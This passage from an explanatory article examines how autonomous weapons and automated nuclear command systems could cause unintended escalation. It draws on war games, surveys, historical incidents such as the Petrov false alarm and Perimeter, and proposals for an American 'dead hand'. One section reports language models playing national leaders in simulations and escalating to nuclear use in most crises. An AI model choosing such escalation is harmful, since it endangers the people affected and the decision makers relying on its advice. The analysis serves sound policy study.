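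Johnson suggests that uncertainty about autonomous weapons might also make an enemy more careful, but points out that a country can hardly demonstrate before a crisis that its weapons will respond automatically. An enemy that doesn't know about the automatic response has no reason to be cautious. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect that better automation could give leaders more time in nuclear operations if armed forces use autonomy properly, but they warn that conventional fighting at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation.

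Horowitz concludes that there isn't enough evidence to choose between the optimistic and pessimistic arguments, and suggests that each may be right at a different time. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much. After some failures they may trust it too little, and with experience their expectations come closer to what it can do. On this model, the danger is greatest soon after armed forces adopt autonomous weapons.

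### What changes when autonomy is an add-on

An add-on can bring many armed forces into that early period of overconfidence at once. A software update can add target selection to thousands of existing drones within days, before either side has changed its training or crisis plans. By contrast, a country that buys a new type of warship gives its rivals years of warning and its own officers years to practise.

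Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that engineers could already convert a remotely controlled drone to fire when simple software recognised a pattern. Leys argued that effective autonomous weapons would not spread easily, because the advanced ones are complex and only the most capable armed forces could build them soon. The fifty-dollar modules now in use in Ukraine support Altmann and Sauer's view for small drones, at least in terms of hardware. Leys may still be right about stealthy submersibles and aircraft that escort fighters.

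An add-on is also hard to see, so when a government truthfully says that people choose every target its drones attack, its rival can't confirm this and may prepare for drones that select targets autonomously. The government itself may be wrong if a workshop near the front has changed the drones' settings without telling headquarters.

Adding modules to existing weapons creates many combinations to test. A country that fits 10 types of module to 20 types of drone has 200 combinations. If its rival also has 200, there are 40,000 possible pairings between the two sides, and each software update can change how some of them behave. Each country can test only its own side of a pairing. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre warns that governments that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing, which could lead to accidents and unintended escalation.

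In his 2016 report, Scharre argues that testing can't eliminate the risk. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures are inevitable, given enough time, in complex systems that are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes the next. Each failure may be simple, but nobody can predict all the ways they will combine. Armed forces can loosen the coupling by adding delays or keeping rival patrols further apart, though delays give up some of the speed they wanted from autonomy.

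How much a module adds to the risk of escalation depends on where its owner uses it. If a drone attacking trucks at the front in Ukraine makes a mistake, it can kill civilians but is unlikely to start a war, because Russia and Ukraine are already fighting one. The same mistake by a drone boat patrolling a disputed strait in peacetime could start a war.

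## What do war games, experiments and real incidents show about escalation?

No known war has started because a weapon chose the wrong target, so most of the evidence about unintended escalation comes from war games and surveys. In these studies, military planners responded mildly when an enemy shot down a drone, but security experts were less forgiving when a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed people by accident. In one war game, fast autonomous weapons caused unintended escalation. There are few real incidents, and people made the decision to fire in the best documented ones.

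### RAND's war game and the automatic setting

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation.

Players also signaled resolve by changing how independently their weapons could act. Switching a weapon to automatic can work as a threat, because the next provocation may then draw fire whether or not anyone still wants to shoot. But as Johnson noted, this works only if the enemy knows about the setting.

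RAND also found that crewed forces seemed to deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, as Leys would expect. But replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment. In Leys's example, where autonomous sentries replace American soldiers in Korea, an ally might therefore be less alarmed than Leys suggests.

RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends war games with more scenarios. A single game has no comparison group, so we cannot know whether the same players would have escalated with slower, human-controlled weapons. The result also depends on how the designers assumed autonomous weapons would behave.

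More recent games have often focused on military value instead. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) explored how long-range underwater drones could help the United States deter or counter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The drones were promising for surveillance before a conflict, mine clearance and swarm attacks in narrow waters, but vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. The council concluded that they would not be decisive, and would be useful only if the navy planned ahead and deployed them in large numbers. If the navy took this advice, it would have many uncrewed craft near Chinese ships before any war began, which would create more opportunities for an incident.

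### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether governments retaliate less for the loss of a drone. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a shootdown.

In the scenario, the fictional country Katunia is in a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. Katunia shoots down a US reconnaissance aircraft with a missile in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned four teams to a version in which the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and three to a version in which it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people on board died. The rest of the scenario was the same for every team.

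All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and a colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. One of them agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, shows of force, and fighter escorts for later flights.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only seven teams. If the type of aircraft didn't matter and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group only 1 time in 35.

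The players' discussions suggest why their plans differed. Players joked about the lost drone, and one called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and one team threatened to use force next time. The teams that lost a crew also tried to limit escalation. One chose to destroy a single missile launcher, and another targeted aircraft hangars to reduce the risk of casualties.

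Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. He varied whether the crewed aircraft's pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, the officers favoured a stronger response to losing a crewed aircraft than an uncrewed one even when the pilot survived, so deaths do not fully explain the difference.

These results support Leys's argument that each incident involving an uncrewed aircraft is less dangerous, but they don't establish that drones make crises safer overall. Lin-Greenberg reports another war game in which players were more willing to shoot down a drone if they expected little retaliation. Governments may also send more patrols, as Leys expects, and repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response. No study mentioned here measures how many extra incidents this would cause,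 so we can't yet tell whether they would outweigh the lower danger of each one.

All the players planned for the American side, and their decisions had no real consequences. The Predator in the scenario was a remotely piloted aircraft that had not attacked anyone, so the experiment is better evidence about sending machines into danger than about letting them choose targets.

### When a machine kills by mistake

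In a survey experiment reported in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) had American national security experts read about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts considered retaliation more justified if the weapon was AI-enabled than if only human operators were involved. Leys suggested the opposite tendency, that a malfunction might give leaders a reason not to retaliate, because nobody ordered the attack.

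This may be because people forgive a frightened soldier more easily than a government that chose to rely on a machine. Whatever the reason, an owner who blames the software may make the victim angrier. But the respondents were individuals judging a short description, and a president who can wait for an investigation and consult allies might be more cautious.

In a second experiment, experts were less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Distrust of machines can therefore restrain a government that uses AI for its own decisions, but also make it less forgiving of a rival's accident.

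Together with the *Wargame of Drones* results, this suggests that the danger depends on what the machine does. Two drones that destroy each other may cause little anger, but a drone that mistakenly kills a ship's crew could cause more anger than a human gunner who does the same.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put players on the side whose weapon had misfired. They divided 214 experts with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence and academia into 48 teams, which played senior American officials. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats manoeuvre dangerously close to an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. The American commander asks to switch on a new AI defence system that can select targets and fire by itself or wait for a person's approval.

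The researchers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly 70–85 per cent of the time in tests, and told others 95–99 per cent. They also varied how well the crew had been trained. Each team recommended rules for using the system. Whatever they recommended, the president in the game then authorised the system, and three days later a destroyer connected to it fired on the militia boats and caused heavy casualties.

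Some teams learned that China was using the incident to claim control of the sea and air around Taiwan. Others learned that China had condemned the attack but called for calm, and that its boats had withdrawn. China's reaction affected how the teams responded. The system's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect on the rules the teams had recommended earlier.

If experts really ignore accuracy, that is worrying, because over 200 encounters a system that is right 80 per cent of the time makes about 40 mistakes, compared with about 4 for one that is right 98 per cent of the time. But the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. If the teams were divided evenly, each comparison had only 24 teams in each group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 40 percentage points in how often they chose a particular rule.

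Military education may help people take a machine's accuracy into account. Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets' trust in machine identification of targets more closely matched how trustworthy the machine was. But cadets are not yet commanders, and answering a survey is easier than judging a target during an attack.

The war game suggests that an accident doesn't have to determine what happens next, because the teams paid attention to how China responded. But nobody played the Chinese government, whose decision would matter most after such an attack. The game also had no comparison group in which a human gunner killed the same people, so it couldn't show whether autonomy itself changed the response.

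### Language models playing national leaders

In some simulations, language models play presidents and prime ministers. They read about a crisis and choose a policy, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses a target, so these games can help governments judge AI advisers but cannot predict whether a drone's mistake would widen a war. In a 2026 simulation covered by Computer Weekly, nuclear escalation occurred in 95 per cent of the crises. A critical article, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the rules rewarded aggression and forced some sudden escalation, and notes that the models stopped short of nuclear attacks on cities in more than 95 per cent of games. Small changes in instructions can also have large effects. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), telling a small model to consider de-escalation before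 acting reduced its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Models are also not reliable substitutes for human players. When Lamparth and colleagues gave their war game to three OpenAI models, describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's armed forces also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner. Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled it as an F-14 fighter, but the US Navy's investigation attributed the error to the crew. The system's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members associated the plane with a military signal,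 and some reported that it was descending towards the ship.

The captain had only a few minutes to decide. Aegis could fire automatically, but he authorised the launch himself, and the two missiles destroyed the airliner.

The investigation's findings make this case harder to use as a warning about autonomy. Software might have held fire if it had used the recorded height and identification signal, but it might have fired sooner if it had been programmed to attack any unidentified aircraft that approached without answering radio warnings.

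Iranian leaders believed the attack on the airliner was deliberate, as the theory of mistaken attacks predicts, but they did not openly retaliate with force. Two weeks later, Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq. Iran had already lost important territory that year, and in April the US Navy had sunk or badly damaged several of its ships in one day. Some historians think the attack on the airliner helped convince Iran's leaders that the United States was about to enter the war fully.

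The misunderstanding may have helped to end a war, because Iran was too weak to risk a larger one. A stronger country that drew the same conclusion about its enemy's intentions might have retaliated.

### The Global Hawk shootdown of 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guard used a missile to shoot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether the drone had entered Iranian airspace. It carried no weapons and selected no targets, and Iranian officers decided to fire.

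President Trump approved strikes on Iranian sites, then cancelled them. He said he stopped them ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that they might kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. According to Lin-Greenberg, the drone cost $130 million, but Trump emphasised that nobody had been in it and said that a crew "would have made a big, big difference".

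Iran may have made a similar calculation. A Revolutionary Guard commander said his forces had chosen not to shoot down an American patrol aircraft that was flying nearby with 35 people on board. If that is true, the Global Hawk's lack of a crew made it a more attractive target and also made retaliation less likely.

Lin-Greenberg cites this shootdown and three others, which together allow a rough comparison of crewed and uncrewed losses.

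| Date | Aircraft lost | Shot down by | Deaths among the crew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1969 | US reconnaissance plane | North Korea | 31 | Large military mobilisation, but no strikes |
| October 2015 | Russian drone | Turkey | None | No visible retaliation |
| November 2015 | Russian combat jet | Turkey | 1 of 2 | Air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria |
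| June 2019 | US Global Hawk drone | Iran | None | Cyberattack, after Trump cancelled air strikes |

The two Turkish cases are the best match because they involved the same countries and happened only a month apart. Russia responded much more forcefully to the second, in which it lost a jet and one of its pilots died. But Russia may also have thought that ignoring a second incident would look weak.

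The 1969 case shows that having people on board does not make retaliation certain. North Korea killed 31 Americans, but President Nixon, who was already fighting a war in Vietnam, chose not to strike back. The 2019 case is weak evidence of restraint because President Trump had already approved strikes on Iran over the loss of a drone, and he might have gone ahead if he had received a different answer about casualties.

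### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine

Some weapons used in Ukraine since 2024 have selected their own targets, unlike the Vincennes, the Global Hawk and the 2015 drone. In the Ukrainian swarm attack near Bakhmut and the Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, people chose where to send the drones and software apparently picked the particular targets.

Neither attack visibly widened the war. Russia and Ukraine were already trying to kill each other's soldiers in large numbers, and Russia was already bombing petrol stations with other drones. An attack that used autonomous target selection was not necessarily more severe than other attacks at the time. Ukraine also blamed the Russian operators and their government, since people had chosen to attack a civilian site.

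These cases show that armies can use such weapons for years in a major war without suddenly changing its scale. They show much less about two countries at peace, for whom a single death at sea could be a much larger change.

Incidents involving stray weapons from the same war are closer to that situation, although no public evidence suggests that the weapons selected their own targets. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, and a deliberate Russian attack on a NATO member could have brought the alliance into the war. Within about a day, American, Polish and NATO officials said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone off course. The officials had information about the missile's path and waited for an assessment before responding.

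In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down. Trump suggested that the incursion might have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, rejected this. NATO members held consultations and sent more aircraft to the alliance's eastern border, but did not attack Russia.

The missile case ended quickly because allies could establish where the weapon came from. In the drone case, the dispute was about intent, which a flight path can't show, and nobody resolved it. Restraint was easier because nobody had died and both Russia and NATO had strong reasons to avoid war with each other.

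### What so few cases can prove

No machine has started a war, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the public record contains fewer than five clear cases of serious incidents with autonomous weapons between countries at peace. Even if there had been five, each with a 45 per cent chance of leading to war, all five would end peacefully about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). It would take about 60 incidents, all ending peacefully, to rule out a risk of more than 5 per cent per incident with 95 per cent confidence.

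Past restraint may also make wider use look less dangerous than it would be. Armed forces have mostly used automatic weapons to defend ships and bases, or in wars that had already begun. They have been slower to let weapons choose targets near a rival's forces in peacetime, when a mistake could do the most political damage. People have often still been able to reject a bad warning, as a Soviet officer did during a false missile alarm in 1983. Cheap modules could spread to navies and border forces with less training and fewer human checks.

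Governments can also hide incidents. A navy whose drone boat fires at the wrong vessel has a reason to keep the boat's logs secret, especially if nobody was hurt. If the incident led to fighting, the other government might call it a deliberate attack, and historians might never learn that a software error caused it.

Other selection effects make the danger look larger. Journalists and researchers are more likely to hear about a weapon that kills hundreds of people than one that misses, malfunctions over empty sea or damages a machine its owner is willing to lose. Russia publicly ignored the drone that Turkey shot down in October 2015, and other governments may have ignored losses that neither side announced. Counting such incidents would lower the share that led to escalation.

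War games exaggerate the risk of escalation in a similar way because their designers start with a crisis and give players something to respond to. Days when two drone patrols keep their distance may be far more common than crises, but a game about one would teach little. Players can also take larger risks than real leaders because no one will die if they are wrong.

The evidence best supports the narrow claim that governments usually have more room for restraint when only a machine is lost. The effect of letting the machine choose its own targets is much less certain. To measure it, researchers would need to simulate the same crisis with human-controlled and autonomous weapons, have one team own the weapon and another suffer the attack, and repeat the game often enough to separate the effect of autonomy from chance.

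## What would autonomy change in nuclear weapons and the decision to launch them?

There is no public proof that any country lets software launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. But nuclear forces have used automation for decades. Software raises the alarm when sensors detect a missile launch, networks carry orders to the crews, and missiles steer themselves to their targets. More autonomy could give leaders extra time or make retaliation more certain. It could also start a war over a false alarm, or send out a nuclear weapon that nobody can recall.

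### Warning, launch order and delivery

| Where automation enters | In use | Planned or in development | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | Satellites and radars whose software alerts human operators | AI that sorts large amounts of military data, in China and Russia | Software that predicts an attack before any missile flies |
| Order to launch | Automated message networks, fast retargeting, and Russia's Perimeter system | AI to help American staff, with a person still deciding | An American system that picks and orders the response itself |
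| Vehicle that carries the warhead | Missiles that fly to preset coordinates | Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo | Nuclear-armed drones that patrol for days |

Even simple automation can make an accident worse. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. But Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that Russian missiles return automatically to their wartime targets in the United States if someone launches them without a flight plan. This lets Russia retarget its whole force in about ten seconds, but it also means an accidental launch could destroy an American city.

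### The Petrov false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where officers checked satellite warnings of American missile launches. The satellite system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Petrov knew it well because his main job was to improve its software.

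The table follows Petrov's account in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), except for his reasoning about the five missiles, which comes from *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

| Signal | Petrov's judgement |
|---|---|
| A siren sounds, a red screen shows "launch", and the computer rates the alert's reliability as "highest" | The alert is suspiciously strong, because a real target would have to pass 28 or 29 separate checks |
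| The computer reports four more launches and changes the message to "missile strike" | Nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles |
| Other operators who watch for American missiles have seen none | This supports his doubts, although his instructions tell him to rely on the computer |
| No rule limits how long he may think, but each second leaves Soviet leaders less time | He telephones army headquarters and reports a malfunction |
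| Twenty-three minutes pass without an explosion | The alarm was false |

Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. Forden and colleagues think the satellite saw sunlight reflected from high clouds. The sun, the satellite and an American missile base in Montana were in line at that moment, so the reflection could look like the heat of a rocket. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

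Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when, as they often do, they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Several levels of command stood between him and a launch, and the alarm may have reached the General Staff automatically. Some specialists on Soviet forces also argue that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before firing. Still, it was a very tense year, and he couldn't be sure how his superiors would respond if he reported a confirmed attack.

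### What a machine would have done

A machine that followed Petrov's instructions would have reported an attack, because the alert had passed every check. Whether it then launched missiles would have depended on the launch rule. Under a rule to fire on a satellite warning alone, the machine would have started a nuclear war. A rule that also required confirmation from ground radars would have prevented the launch, but waiting for the radars in a real attack would have left Soviet leaders about 15 minutes to respond instead of 30. A rule that required a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil first would also have prevented the launch.

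Programmers could have written Petrov's reasoning about five missiles into the software, but an enemy who learned of the rule could have tried to kill the Soviet leadership with four. The rule would also have failed in other false alarms. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show changing numbers of Soviet missiles, at times far more than five. American officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack.

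The computer's "highest" rating was also easy to misread, because it measured how well the signal matched a missile launch, not how likely the United States was to attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an American attack on any night was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a serious false alarm from the new satellites was 1 in 100. About 99 per cent of alarms would then be false, even if they all looked exactly like launches.

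Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a warning system should display what its sensors measured. If the screen had shown "flash" instead of "missile strike", Petrov would have had to interpret the signal himself, which takes longer but makes it harder to accept the computer's conclusion unthinkingly. Modern AI could make checking that conclusion more difficult. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain its assessment is correct.

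AI could also prevent false alarms. Software that compared the satellite image with the position of the sun, the weather over Montana and the radar data might have identified the reflection within seconds. Engineers can train software to recognise sunlight on clouds from many recordings, but they have none of a real nuclear attack, so nobody can properly test whether the same software would recognise one.

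This lack of data is a bigger problem for software meant to predict an attack before any launch. In the years before Petrov's alarm, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a computer program called VRYAN to calculate whether the United States was gaining a decisive advantage and when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply reports that fitted their leaders' fears, and the program turned those reports into numbers that seemed to confirm the fears. A newer program could repeat this mistake with far more data.

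### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", so that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. From interviews with former Soviet officers and a 2009 article in *Wired*, Horowitz and colleagues and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describe roughly this sequence:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis.
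2. Sensors look for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If the link works and no further sign of attack appears for between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down. If the link is dead, it gives launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
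5. If those officers decide to fire, they launch rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missiles in their silos.

Accounts differ on how much of the Soviet Perimeter system is automatic. Blair (1993), an American specialist on nuclear command, wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. He described a Soviet exercise on 13 November 1984 in which two long-range missiles flew 40 minutes apart. Experts long described Perimeter as fully automatic, according to TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, but more recent accounts include the officers in the bunker.

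Former Soviet officials also gave conflicting accounts. Two confirmed that the system was active but did not make clear how automatic it was. Two others recalled that the Soviet Union had studied or even developed a dead hand but never put it into service. All four could be right if Moscow rejected a fully automatic version and built one that left the last step to people. This is the most likely explanation, but no public document settles it. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that Perimeter has been improved and still works.

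The officers in the bunker might have little real choice. They would know that the sensors had detected an explosion and that headquarters was not answering, and they would have been trained to fire in that situation. *Wired* imagined a 25-year-old junior officer on duty.

RAND's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016) lists a false signal from Perimeter as one of three ways an unintended nuclear war could start. The system needs two signs of an attack, but one event could produce both. For example, if terrorists exploded a nuclear bomb in Moscow during a crisis, the sensors would detect it and the link to the General Staff might fail, even though no country had attacked.

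Perimeter may nevertheless have made a hasty launch less likely. Former officers said it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union also kept it secret, which makes little sense if its purpose was to frighten Washington. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that the country could still retaliate if the warning proved true. Without it, he might have felt he had to fire at once or lose his missiles.

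The United States had its own rockets for transmitting launch orders, but people had to send the order. From 1968, its Strategic Automated Command Control System could keep delivering an order after an attack had destroyed the command centres, if a person had already started the process.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

The usual argument for automating a launch is that certain retaliation makes an attack less likely. An enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing the president or cutting communications, and an automatic system would remove that hope.

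Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an AI system that can order a nuclear launch, because new weapons leave too little time to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched missile about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might take six. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. The AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and order the launch.

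The proposed American system would be more dangerous than Perimeter in one important way, because it would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, whereas Perimeter acts only after a nuclear explosion. In a false alarm like that of 26 September 1983, Perimeter would have done nothing, but a system that relied on satellite warnings might have fired.

Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives:

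- The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. The president could then wait, but many Americans might already be dead.
- It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent. They call this contrary to American values.
- It could place missiles close to its rivals so that they had equally little time, and hope that shared fear would lead to an arms control treaty. One country's refusal to take part could ruin this plan.

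They admitted that AI has failed in many ways and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by practice, the way a program learns Go. They also wrote that their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever solution Washington chose. O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

One weakness of the proposal is that AI can't respond to a missile that no sensor has detected, and Lowther and McGiffin worry about cruise missiles that fly low and avoid radar. AI can shorten the time needed to decide and to send the order, but those are the steps where a person is most useful.

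The United States also doesn't have to fire within six minutes to be able to retaliate. It keeps nuclear-armed submarines at sea, and an enemy would find it extremely hard to destroy all of them at once. A surprise attack threatens the president and the communications network more than it threatens the weapons. More protected command posts, backup radio links and clear rules on who takes over from a dead president would address that danger without letting software decide whether to launch.

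An automatic system also has to prevent more wars than it causes. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 5 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If a mistaken war is as bad as a deliberate one, the system is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 1 in 1,000. It can't do that if the chance of an attack is already below 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows the chance of a mistaken launch or of a deliberate attack, and no test could establish that the software was safe enough.

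An automatic launch system could also be hacked. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites war games in which many players who could attack the enemy's nuclear command network through a software weakness did so. Such an attack could trigger an automatic launch, or prevent one and so defeat the system's purpose.

### Threats that a leader can't take back

A leader could also automate a launch to make a nuclear threat more believable. Such threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would ruin the country that made them. If a computer will launch even if the leader later changes their mind, the enemy can no longer count on the leader to back down.

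Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks its troops with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin makes the final decision on whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system will launch automatically. In the first experiment, 800 members of the public each read one version.

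When asked what would happen if NATO ignored the threat, those who read about the automatic system put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty per cent of the first group strongly opposed ignoring the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the second. The researchers then repeated the experiment with less dramatic wording on about 1,060 members of the public and 117 members of Parliament. All three experiments produced some evidence that automation strengthens a threat, but the results were inconsistent.

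The scenario made the threat unusually easy to believe, because British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Russia had switched the system on. Few governments could offer such proof in a real crisis. The automatic threat also didn't work on everyone, and if NATO had attacked anyway, Putin would have had no way to stop the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but they worry that a leader who wants to seize territory may find them tempting.

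### Why a weaker nuclear power might automate

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a country is more likely to accept the risks of automation if it fears that an enemy could destroy its nuclear forces in a first strike. The United States could still retaliate if it missed the first signs of an attack, because its submarines would survive. A country with a few dozen missiles at known bases might lose all of them, so it has more reason to respond quickly, even to a doubtful warning.

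This difference affects how a government sets its warning system. American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials, according to research that Horowitz and colleagues cite, have worried more that their sensors would miss a real attack. As with a drone's detector, software that rarely misses an attack will usually raise more false alarms. China has since expanded its nuclear forces considerably, which may make its leaders less afraid of losing them all.

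A weak government may have other reasons to automate its nuclear forces. A dictator who fears a coup could use automation to keep nuclear weapons under the control of a few trusted people instead of many officers. Nuclear-armed drones might be a cheaper substitute for long-range bombers. A country that expects to lose a conventional war might threaten automatic nuclear retaliation to limit how far its enemy goes.

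North Korea has come closest to announcing a policy of automated nuclear launch. A law it adopted in September 2022 provides for an "automatic" and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine would order the strike or officers would follow instructions given in advance. An enemy planning to kill North Korea's leader would have to consider both possibilities.

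Fear of attack does not always lead a government to fully automate nuclear launch. The Soviet Union feared an American first strike enough to build Perimeter, but apparently still left the final decision to people. A government that distrusts its own officers may also distrust the engineers who write its launch software. A country with weak forces often has weak sensors too, which are a poor basis for an automatic launch.

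### Poseidon and nuclear-armed drones

An ordinary ballistic missile is already highly automated after launch, and nobody can call it back. But people choose its target before launch, it follows a predictable path, and it arrives within about half an hour. A nuclear-armed drone could travel for days, select its own route or, in principle, its own target.

Poseidon, formerly known as Status-6, is the closest existing example. Putin presented it in 2018 as an underwater drone with a very large nuclear warhead, for use against coastal targets and aircraft carrier groups. Russia developed Poseidon partly because it feared that American missile defences could stop its ballistic missiles. In October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon in a test and that the drone's nuclear power unit had run.

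A Russian report suggested that Poseidon might use AI to avoid the ships and aircraft hunting it. H. I. Sutton, a submarine specialist, expected its route planning to be simple because simple systems are more reliable. Horowitz and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2019 and found no evidence that Poseidon could select its own target.

If Poseidon chooses only its route, it will still attack the city or port that its commanders picked. But they may not know exactly where it is, and a navigation error could take it into another country's waters. Attacking ships is harder because they move. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, Poseidon would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, to New York. An aircraft carrier moving at 30 knots could travel more than 1,200 nautical miles in that time. To hit a carrier at long range, Poseidon would need updated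 information from its commanders or would have to search for the carrier on its own. If it searched, it could mistake another country's ships for its target and start a nuclear war with a country outside the conflict.

**Recall.** Governments could agree to a ceasefire during the torpedo's 41-hour journey, and if nobody could recall the torpedo, it would then break the ceasefire. The journey would take about 57 hours from the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia. It would take less than 11 hours from near Bermuda, but a submarine would first have to carry the torpedo there without being caught.

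Radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so a recall order might not reach an underwater weapon. The weapon's receiver could also give hackers a way in. Removing the receiver would prevent that kind of attack, but then no one could stop the weapon after launch.

**Loss of contact.** A country can send an aircraft on patrol before deciding to use a nuclear weapon, which raises a different problem from a torpedo already on its way to a target. Uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours without landing, about twice as long as the longest B-2 bomber missions. Keeping nuclear weapons in the air could reassure a country that fears losing them on the ground. But a bomber's crew still have physical control of the bomb if they lose contact, while a drone can only do what its owner programmed. If it is programmed to continue to a target, a radio fault could start a nuclear war.

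An uncrewed vehicle carrying a nuclear weapon could be captured. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. If the drone had carried a nuclear weapon, electronic locks might have kept anyone from detonating it, but Iran would still have had the warhead's design and nuclear material. A Poseidon torpedo that broke down in shallow water could expose both its warhead and its reactor to the same risk.

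American officers have been reluctant to risk putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft. The B-21 bomber can in principle fly without a crew, but in 2016 General Robin Rand, who led the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted people on board, especially for nuclear missions. In 2012 a Russian general suggested that his country could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

Poseidon adds less to Russia's power than its size suggests. It can't reach missile silos or command posts far from the sea, and Russia already has ballistic missiles that can destroy coastal cities. It is useful to Moscow mainly as a backup in case American defences or non-nuclear attacks on Russia's nuclear forces make those missiles less dependable.

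### Promises of human control

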